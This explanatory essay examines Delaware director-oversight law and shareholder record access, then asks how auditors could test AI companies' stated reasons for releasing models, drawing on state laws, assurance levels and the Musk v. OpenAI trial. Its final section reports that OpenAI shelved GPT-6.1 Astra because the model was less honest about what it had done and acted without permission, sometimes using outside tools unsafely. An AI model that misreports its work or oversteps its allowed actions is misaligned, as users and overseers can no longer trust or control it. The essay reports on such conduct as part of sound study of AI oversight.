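Most Delaware companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder who sues them for failing to supervise the company must show bad faith. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and later cases, she can do this by showing either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring and reporting, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Before suing, she can inspect company records under a Delaware statute, Section 220.

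*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker. In 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated its products and killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder inspected its records and alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no requirement that managers report on it. Managers had received troubling reports in the years before the deaths, but the minutes contained no sign that they had told the board.

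The trial court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that following regulations did not show that the directors had tried to monitor safety themselves. He thought the complaint supported a reasonable inference that they had not tried.

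The inference from silence was fair because Blue Bell's managers allegedly gave the board some favourable news about food safety, which made it harder to explain why the troubling reports never came up. If the minutes had recorded only votes, the absence of those reports would have meant little. Inferring bad faith needs more care, because directors who seldom discuss safety may honestly believe that their managers have it under control. Delaware law makes that inference easier by treating a complete lack of effort on such a central risk as bad faith, so the shareholder does not have to discover why the directors did nothing.

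*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to a much larger set of documents. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages of company records. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found no evidence in them of a board committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, regular board discussion of it, or a procedure for bringing safety problems to the board. The board's audit committee handled mainly financial risks.

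The board did not hold a call about the first crash until late November, and attendance was optional. Zurn concluded that the directors had treated the crash mainly as a publicity and litigation problem. She allowed the claims against them to proceed, both for failing to set up a system and for ignoring a warning.

The most revealing evidence came from comparing the records with what David Calhoun, then the lead director, had told the press. He had said that the board met very soon after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. On the facts alleged, this was untrue. Zurn reasoned that the directors must have known what proper oversight looked like, since Calhoun had publicly claimed that they had exercised it. A false account of a decision can therefore be evidence of what people knew, even if it does not show why they acted.

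Judges can draw conclusions from missing documents in these cases because the company itself supplies the records. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, reasoned in *In re Tyson Foods* (2007) that a company has every reason to hand over papers that help its directors, so if none appear, they probably do not exist. By contrast, judges reviewing federal agencies usually apply a presumption of regularity, which favours officials when the record contains no sign that they considered something improper.

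Both rulings were made without a trial. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers agreed to pay, so no court heard them explain their thinking.

### Emails and the 2025 amendment

Minutes are of little use if directors do their real business elsewhere. KT4 Partners, an investor in the software company Palantir, asked for information under an investors' rights agreement. Soon afterwards, Palantir and other investors made a change to the agreement that removed KT4's right to the information. KT4 asked to inspect records about the change, including emails. The trial judge found reason to suspect wrongdoing but refused the emails.

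In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir Technologies* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that KT4, a shareholder, was entitled to Palantir's emails because the evidence suggested that Palantir had conducted the business in question informally by email. Chief Justice Strine added that a company that records its decisions in minutes, resolutions and official letters can usually satisfy a shareholder's request for records with those documents alone. This rule is sensible when the formal documents are honest, but it also protects a company that leaves its real reasons out of the minutes and discusses them only by email.

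In March 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' access further. The amended Section 220 lists what a shareholder can normally inspect, including:

- board and committee minutes, and records of any action the board or a committee took;
- materials that the directors received in connection with those actions;
- annual financial statements for the past three years;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

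Emails are not on the list of records a shareholder may inspect. If a company has no minutes, a judge may order it to produce their functional equivalent, which could include emails. Otherwise, a shareholder who wants more must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential to her purpose. She would struggle to prove that an email is essential before reading it. In *Tweed*, Lord Bingham made a similar point about the old English rule on disclosure.

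A shareholder could probably still bring a case like *Marchand*, which depended on what the minutes left out. The Boeing complaint would be harder to write because it also drew on emails between the chief executive and directors. The wording about board materials covers papers connected with actions the board took, so a company might also argue that it need not produce a safety report that the directors received but did not act on.

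Companies had reason to want a change, because a shareholder could demand an expensive search of thousands of emails before proving anything. A shareholder whose lawsuit survives the motion to dismiss can still obtain emails and question directors under oath. The amendment therefore does the most harm to shareholders who need evidence from emails to survive that motion.

### Do these rules reward tidy paperwork?

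An organisation that knows what evidence an auditor or a judge will look for can create it. A credit manager can sign every form and add a plausible note. A company's lawyers can put safety on the agenda of every board meeting and record that the directors discussed it. Agencies have had a similar incentive to write short explanations since *Camp v. Pitts*.

PCAOB inspectors read auditors' files and report how often a firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (September 2026) called the latest improvement at the largest firms "astonishing". Better audits could explain the improvement, but so could better-written files or gentler inspections, and the results alone cannot show which it was.

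A later Delaware case, *City of Detroit Police and Fire Retirement System v. Hamrock* (2022), shows the same difficulty. After gas explosions in Massachusetts killed one person and damaged many homes in 2018, shareholders sued the directors of NiSource, the pipeline operator's parent company. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, partly because the board had a safety committee that met regularly and received reports. Those meetings and reports are good evidence that the directors made some effort, which was the legal question, but much weaker evidence that the committee's work influenced what the company did.

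The objection is strongest against rules under which a complete formal record ends the inquiry, as it usually does for a shareholder under the 2025 amendment. It has less force against an audit in which someone repeats the work, because repeating a credit check would show that the customer failed the policy even if the credit manager had filled in the form perfectly. Evidence from outsiders is also harder to manipulate. Auditors must keep contrary information, so an auditor who removes a colleague's objection from the record has broken a rule, though an inspector may never find out.

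Paperwork created for show can also have real effects. If a board schedules a quarterly safety report only to satisfy its lawyers, the directors will still receive the report. If it contains a warning, they can no longer claim ignorance, and a shareholder may use it to argue that they knowingly ignored a danger. Managers can prevent this by leaving the warning out, as Blue Bell's managers allegedly did. To expose the omission, an investigator would have to compare the board's papers with the test results the managers had at the time.

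## What records of safety decisions can an auditor of an AI company obtain?

An auditor of an AI company can compare the board's papers with managers' test results only if she has access to both. She can see the records that the law requires the company to show her and any others that it agrees to provide in her contract. She can also question staff who are willing to talk, because the mental-processes rule, which protects public officials, does not cover company executives.

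### Does the mental-processes rule fit a company?

Justice Frankfurter thought that the lawyers should never have questioned Henry Wallace about how he reached his decision, because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. That reason does not apply to a company, which is not a branch of government. Justice Holmes's concern for finality in the Nebraska tax case also matters less here, because an auditor who learns why a company released a model does not reopen a judgment that other people have relied on.

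The fear that people will be less candid applies to companies as much as to agencies. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine how outsiders could check whether an AI company follows its *safety framework*, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before developing or releasing a model. They point out that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help prove negligence in a later lawsuit. An engineer who expects this may keep her doubts about a model out of her emails, and the company's lawyers may advise her to do so.

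This is a better argument for keeping an auditor's findings confidential than for refusing her access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that boards and executives, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. An engineer would then have less to fear from the auditor, though a court might still order the company to produce the report.

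The burden on the people who decide is also a concern. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to take up the time of managers, interviewed staff, and the lawyers who oversee what the company discloses. Some of this burden is the same however narrow the review is, so it is hardest on small companies. But a company can limit the burden more easily than an agency can. Wallace faced fifty suits over one set of rates, whereas a company can agree with one auditor on which decisions she will examine and whom she will interview.

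*Chenery* holds an agency to the reasons it gave, and an English authority must explain itself to the court, but a company usually owes nobody a reason for releasing a product and can lawfully do so just to make money. The auditor may therefore find no stated reason that she can test, or find one reason in a blog post and another in a presentation to investors. She can solve this by having the company agree in advance to write down its reasons whenever it makes a release decision. If the company first writes them down when the audit begins, she will have only an account written after the fact.

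### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments brought the act close to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties begin a year later.

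Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which New York and Illinois define as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| What the company must do | Where | Does the duty cover reasons for a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model | All three states | No, only the general procedure |
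| Publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a model | All three | No |
| Publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework | All three | Yes, but only for changing the framework |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | All three | Only if the company chooses to give reasons |
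| Keep for five years whatever it redacts from the documents it must publish | All three | Only if those documents contained reasons |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, for material deviations from the law's requirements |

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central provision of California's SB 53, requires a company to describe how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". Suppose a company publishes a framework under which a safety committee reviews the tests before each release, and later releases a model and publishes a summary of the test results. It has done what the provision requires, but nobody outside the company knows whether the committee met before the company set the launch date, or whether any member objected. The provision does not require the company to record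 either fact.

The duty to justify changes comes closer to a duty to give reasons. If a company raises its danger threshold shortly after a model exceeds the old one, it must publish an explanation. But it has 30 days to do so, long enough to see how people react and tailor the explanation to their reaction. An auditor should therefore ask for the proposal that managers approved, which ought to contain their reasons at the time.

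The ban on misleading statements could cover some pretexts. If a company announces that it delayed a model over a dangerous capability, when the real reason was that it had too few chips to serve customers, it has arguably misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. All three laws exempt honest statements that the company had reasonable grounds to make. An executive who sincerely misremembers why she delayed the model may therefore be exempt if her mistake was reasonable. To enforce the ban against her, officials would need evidence of what she knew when she made the statement, such as a message about the chip shortage.

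New York's wording is slightly stricter. The amending bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. Detail about who reviews a release and when gives an auditor more to check. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, which it might use to specify the records companies must keep. But New York will not require an audit. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the final law left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts.

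### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may make her read documents on its premises and restrict her from copying them or taking notes. These limits could stop her from arranging a large number of internal documents by date and comparing them with the official account, which is how the parties and judges exposed the pretexts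 in the census and Apple cases.

The audit provision mentions materials but not interviews. An auditor could argue that she is still entitled to interviews, because the Act requires her to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and financial auditors question staff in every audit. She would be safer if her contract gave her the right to interview people.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If she finds a material deviation, she must include "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". This is as close as any of the three laws comes to requiring an inquiry into the reasons for a decision. However, a company that fully follows its framework has no deviation to explain, even if it releases a model to beat a rival. The Act also leaves unclear whether the auditor must test the rationale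 or may simply repeat it. If managers tell her that they skipped a test because it duplicated another one, she could arguably report that explanation without checking whether anyone had thought of it at the time.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them, and this may reveal more about the reasons for its decisions. An organisation chart can show that the company has a head of safety, but not whether anyone listens to her. To judge that, the auditor would want to find a release that the head of safety opposed and see what her colleagues did next. Evidence of how they answered her objection would also help explain why they went ahead.

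The company must keep the full audit report while it deploys a model and for five years afterwards, but the audit provision does not require it to keep the minutes and messages behind its decisions. If its chat system deletes messages after a day, as Google's did, the most useful evidence may be gone months before the auditor arrives.

The company must also publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information she reviewed. Unless the company redacts that description, readers should be able to tell whether she examined records of particular decisions or only the company's policies.

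Employees who know the reason for a decision may prefer to tell the authorities rather than the auditor. The text that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed before final passage protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. A sales manager who heard the chief executive choose a launch date would not be covered, though she might have rights under the state's general whistleblower law. The engrossed text protects disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company but does not list the outside auditor, so an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement could reasonably worry about answering the auditor's questions.

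### What companies have promised

AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they were following their frameworks. OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls, a narrower subject. The third draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks.

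A company can promise to have someone check its compliance with a safety framework without promising to record who approved a release or why. If the framework is vague, the reviewer also has little to check. In its 2025 framework, for example, Anthropic said that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It could consult nobody without violating the framework, so the absence of an expert's opinion from the file would not show that it had broken a promise.

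Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such options with commitments that name a trigger. A company might promise to obtain a written opinion from an outside expert before deciding whether to release any model that scores above a set level on a biological weapons test. An auditor who finds such a score but no opinion has evidence of a breach and a reason to ask what the company relied on instead. A firm commitment also helps to show, as *Wetton* requires, that the opinion would probably have existed.

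Some frameworks also make competition an official consideration. Homewood and colleagues cite Meta's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks as defining acceptable risk partly by what competitors have deployed. Under such a rule, a company that releases a model because a rival has released a similar one may be following its framework. The rival's launch would be a pretext only if it had not influenced the decision. An auditor should therefore check which reasons a framework permits before treating a message about a competitor as evidence of a hidden motive.

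### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can place in the result. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, but they are frank about what the cheaper audits would miss.

| Level | Decision records | Interviews | What the audit can detect | What the auditor takes on trust |
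|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Signed statements, an organisation chart, and a little non-public information about decisions on one system | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company tells her |
| AAL-2, moderate | Release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions | Safety, security, policy and product staff, about how decisions are made in practice | Carelessness, selective use of favourable test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas she examines | That her samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving her |
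| AAL-3, high | Any decision, with continuous access to internal communications about safety and security | All relevant staff | Most concealment and material misrepresentation | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent teams, and logs that reveal tampering | Staff, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

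An AAL-1 audit typically lasts from a few weeks to a few months. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months and might cost $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

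At AAL-1, the auditor learns who was supposed to make a decision, but has little besides the company's word for why they made it. At AAL-2, she can read the decision record and ask the people involved what happened. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what such an audit might conclude, that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". That would be useful to know, but it resembles repeating the credit manager's check. It shows that the company's rules allowed the release, but managers who had settled on a launch date for commercial reasons could have followed the same rules.

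AAL-2 gives the auditor some evidence from outside the safety team. She can interview product staff and see records of how the company divided its computing power. If managers say they postponed a launch because of a safety test, she can check whether the company had set aside enough computing power to serve customers on the original date. Such records are hard to alter to fit a later story because many teams plan their work around them.

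At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions, including deployments and exceptions to safety rules, as the company makes them, before memories fade. An auditor who hears the arguments in March can compare her notes with the reasons the company publishes in May. But managers may speak differently in front of an auditor, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee did once they expected their discussions to be published. Managers could also agree on a launch privately and then stage a careful discussion for the auditor.

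Continuous access at AAL-3 also covers only communications "related to safety and security". If a company's actual reason for a release was a sales target, the evidence may be in messages between the finance and sales teams that never mention safety. In the Apple case, some of the most damaging documents were about revenue. An AAL-3 auditor could probably demand such messages, because she would have authority to examine any decision, but she would have to think to ask for them.

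AAL-4 adds less to an inquiry into reasons than its cost suggests. Much of the extra effort is spent detecting secret training runs and tampering with hardware. Inspecting a computer chip may establish that a company trained no hidden model, but it will not explain why the company decided to release a model. Interviews at short notice are more relevant, because staff have less time to agree on an account.

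A company can refuse access at any level. If it does so without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, and they cite financial auditing standards as a precedent. But when managers refuse to sign a representation letter, a financial auditor ordinarily gives no opinion or withdraws. Readers then learn that something is missing, but not what it contained. An adverse inference is fair if the company logs every release decision but withholds the log for one of them. It is weaker if the company withholds only a lawyer's advice, because companies routinely claim privilege over it whether it helps or hurts them.

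### Where the reasons are likely to be

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources into four tiers. The tiers run from how a company intends to govern itself down to what its systems did:

- **Structural sources** include organisation charts, board minutes, management's signed statements and interviews with senior executives.
- **Procedural sources** include internal reports, approval emails, request tickets and interviews with the people who run each process.
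- **Operational sources** include interviews with ordinary staff, team messages, meetings that the reviewer attends and walkthroughs of a task from start to finish.
- **Technical sources** include test results, system logs, and the reviewer's own tests of the models.

The first three tiers all mix records with testimony. Moving down them reduces an auditor's reliance on people who speak officially for the company, but not on testimony in general. A minimal review would use only structural sources, because they take few resources to obtain and reveal few secrets. This is the worst choice for an inquiry into reasons, since board minutes and executives are the most likely sources of the official account.

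Approval emails and tickets are more promising because they are dated and people usually write them to get something done rather than to explain a decision to outsiders. If an engineer asks in a ticket for two more days of testing and a manager replies that the date cannot move, the ticket is good evidence of what mattered to that manager. Technical sources help mainly with timing. A log can prove that a safety test finished six hours after the company approved the release, so the result cannot have been a reason for the approval. If the test finished before the approval, the log doesn't show whether anyone read the result.

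Reviewers also have to decide what to measure. Homewood and colleagues describe turning a framework into a list of controls that a reviewer marks "yes" or "no", such as whether staff met after each release to discuss the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). The list makes compliance easier to judge, but a reviewer who marks "yes" for the meeting does not learn what people said there. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish reviews of compliance with a framework from reviews of whether the framework is adequate, but a company could pass both and still have given a false reason for a release.

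The choice of reviewer matters for the same reason. According to Homewood and colleagues, firms that evaluate AI models know the most about AI but have never conducted a compliance review. Law firms know little about frontier AI but are skilled at interviewing witnesses and conducting internal investigations. An inquiry into why a company released a model needs both kinds of expertise. Hiring a law firm may make the findings legally privileged, which could encourage staff to speak freely, but the company could then withhold what they said from everyone else.

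### Staff who keep quiet

Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to untraceable channels once they know a reviewer will read their messages. Google's deleted chats show how easily an organisation can do this when it faces the threat of lawsuits. An auditor of an AI company may be even less likely to notice, because she will see a tidy set of approvals and may not know how much the same people used to argue in writing. She could compare messages about a recent release with messages about a release from before the audits began. A sudden drop in disagreement might mean that the later model was safer, or that employees had moved their arguments elsewhere.

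Employees may also keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Shared rewards can add to the pressure. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when all their members stood to gain, and suggest that a model's deployment or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. If so, the employees who know most about why a company released a model may also have gained most from the release.

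However, Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees improve their work when they expect an audit, and that some tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. None of this research concerns AI companies, so it cannot show which effect would be larger there.

Private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear instructions about what staff may disclose should help employees speak openly. Anonymity works best for questions about the whole company, such as whether launch dates usually take priority over testing. It helps little when only three people attended the decisive meeting, because managers could easily guess who had spoken. Homewood and colleagues also suggest paying bonuses for compliance, but a bonus that depended on a clean review would give employees another reason to hide a breach.

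### What auditors can obtain in late 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They knew of some very recent assessments at that level, and thought AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They expected AAL-3 no earlier than 2027. When a developer gave outsiders access to non-public information, it usually did so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely saw. The developer could also influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessor published.

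This control matters especially when an evaluator is investigating the reasons for a decision. A company may let her attack its model for three weeks but refuse to show her the messages in which managers chose the release date. Her report on the model could be accurate and still mislead readers into thinking she had examined the decision.

California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the senator who sponsored SB 813, calls the bill the first framework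 of its kind in the country.

As CIO Dive describes them, the two laws deal with who may assess AI systems and by what standards. A registered auditor may be harder to pressure and easier to hold to account, but registration does not entitle her to read a company's messages. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require an audit, and the Illinois audits will not begin until 2028. Until then, an auditor who wants to know why a company released a model depends mainly on her contract. Before signing it, she should ask for the right to see the decision log and interview the people named in it. She should also ask the company to agree to preserve the finance and product teams' messages about the launch, because it may otherwise delete them before she knows which ones matter.

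## How would an auditor test the stated reason for a model release?

An auditor who has the decision log and permission to interview the people named in it still has to determine whether the company's stated reason was the real one. Two inquiries into OpenAI show that much can remain unsettled even after witnesses have testified under oath and lawyers have read thousands of documents.

### Did OpenAI's lawyers exempt a model?

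OpenAI has a deployment safety board that reviews new models before release. In May 2026, jurors in *Musk v. OpenAI* in Oakland, California, heard evidence about whether one model had needed that review. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, had accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its non-profit mission.

On 6 May the jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth. Jason Kwon headed the legal department at the time, and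 the New Yorker has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Altman testified six days later. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, but it mentions no specific answer about the exemption. An investigator can do little with a general denial, but could have checked the claim if Altman had said that a particular lawyer cleared the model on a particular day.

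The documents that Ortutay and O'Brien describe do not settle the matter either. In texts sent after the board dismissed him in November 2023, Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "Sam this is very bad". These texts are not evidence of what he had told her earlier about a model. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The memo was written at the time, but its general accusation is weak evidence of what Altman said in one conversation. Any part of the memo that came from Murati would also not be independent of her testimony.

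Murati claimed that Altman told her the lawyers had exempted the model, that they had not done so, and that he was not telling the truth. An auditor should check each claim separately. Kwon could say what his department had advised, though any written advice would be better evidence. If a lawyer had said that a variant of an approved model might not need a new review, Altman could have overstated that advice without meaning to deceive anyone. Even proof that he lied would not establish why he wanted to avoid the review. He might have been trying to meet a launch date or have thought the model harmless.

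Both witnesses had personal interests at stake. Murati now runs her own AI company, and Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also reports Murati saying that she had wanted Altman to stay in 2023 and had pressed the board to explain more fully why it dismissed him. Someone inventing a story to hurt him would have had little reason to add that.

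The court never had to choose between them, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims.

Another episode described at the trial would be easier to check. NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. An auditor would need only the dates of the deployment and the board's review to confirm this. She would still need to find out whether someone had decided to go ahead without the review or had simply failed to ask for it.

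### The review of Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 because, it said, he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He was reinstated within days, and on 8 December a special committee of the reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and read more than 30,000 documents. Few inquiries into an AI company have examined the reasons for a decision so directly.

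In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm had concluded that the old board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, and that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. On the separate question of whether that reason was good enough, WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

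Later testimony partly supports this account. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, told the court in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. But TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists what looks like a safety concern, the deployment of GPT-4 in India, among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Both accounts could be right. A director might have worried less about what GPT-4 would do in India than about learning of the launch too late. Classing that worry as "safety" or "trust" is a matter of judgement, and the summary does not show how WilmerHale made that judgement. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

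A full report might have explained it, but there may not be one. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the review did not produce a written report. OpenAI's announcement mentions that WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times and that the committee released a summary, which is consistent with that account but does not confirm it. If the lawyers delivered their findings only orally, outsiders cannot check the summary against them. The committee that chose what to publish also belonged to a board that had already decided to keep Altman. Auditing rules do not let a financial auditor replace missing documentation of her own work with an oral explanation.

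### From rival reasons to interviews

An auditor should begin by writing down which decision she is investigating. A company may choose a launch month in January, approve the model in May and move the date in June, each time for a different reason. She should then list the reasons that could explain the decision, alone or in combination, including some the company has not mentioned. For a delayed model, these might be a bad safety test result, too few chips to serve customers, an unfinished product or a request from a regulator. She should make the list before opening the files, because someone who starts with a single theory can arrange almost any set of documents around it, as Justice Thomas warned in his corkboard analogy.

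Next, she lists the traces that each reason would probably have left. If a safety test caused the delay, engineers should have reported the result before the date moved, and the company should have assigned people to fix the problem. If the company lacked chips, its capacity forecasts should have fallen short of expected demand, and the new date might match a chip delivery. A press release about safety would not help much, since a company might issue one in either case.

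The auditor can then build a timeline, using as far as possible records that weren't made to explain the decision. Computer logs show when a test finished, and purchase orders and calendar invitations show what staff were preparing for. She looks for when people began acting as though the release date had changed. A test that finished after that cannot have been the reason for the change, just as Apple's consultants reported too late to have supplied the reason for its commission.

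With the dates fixed, she reads the messages and minutes in chronological order and notes where they contradict each other or stop. Suppose the engineers report a failed test on Monday and the launch team cancels its bookings on Thursday, but nobody wrote anything about the decision in between. The auditor now knows which three days to ask about, and the calendar may show who met.

The auditor should leave interviews until last, but if the decision is recent, she should get a short account from each person early. In the later interviews, each person should first tell the story without seeing the documents. She can then follow *Gestmin* and use most of the questioning to test the documents. "Who told you the date had moved, and what did they say?" is a better question than "Was safety the reason?", because other people can confirm or contradict the answer. After that she can raise the contradictions.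 She should also ask about motives, since someone may give a reason that is not on her list.

The same method would help with Murati's claim. The lawyers may have exempted the model, Altman may have misunderstood them or misrepresented their advice, or Murati may misremember what he told her. If the lawyers did exempt it, the auditor would expect to find a request for advice and perhaps similar exemptions for earlier models. If they did not, and Murati noticed at the time, she might have written to Kwon that week. The safety board's schedule would show whether the model ever appeared on it. The auditor should ask Altman and Murati about the conversation only after checking these records.

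Sometimes the auditor will find good evidence for two reasons and no way to rank them. She should then report both, along with any reasons she has ruled out.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. The company gave an unusually specific reason. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain also said it was more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

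Jain did not claim the model was worse in every way, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets hard. The improvement makes her account more plausible, because a model trained to persist may also be more inclined to ignore limits.

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI gave this reason, but they cannot confirm the test results behind it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations. OpenAI publishes detailed results in a system card when it launches a model, so cancelling the launch removed the usual occasion for publishing them. The later news stories drew on the same interview with Jain, so they do not independently confirm what she said.

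An auditor with access to the company could compare the stated reason with the other possible reasons below. Nobody has shown that any of those other reasons influenced OpenAI.

| Possible reason | Evidence an auditor could look for | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed safety tests | Results dated before the decision, and a discussion of whether they met the bar | Jain's statement |
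| A pause in the use of OpenAI's most capable models prevented further testing | Unfinished tests, and messages about when they could resume | OpenAI disclosed an incident on 25 September and paused work on these models |
| OpenAI wanted to look cautious to courts and politicians | Advice from legal or policy staff before the decision | Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate hearing was due that week |
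| Another launch had little commercial value | Sales forecasts and plans for computing power | OpenAI had released three other models that month |

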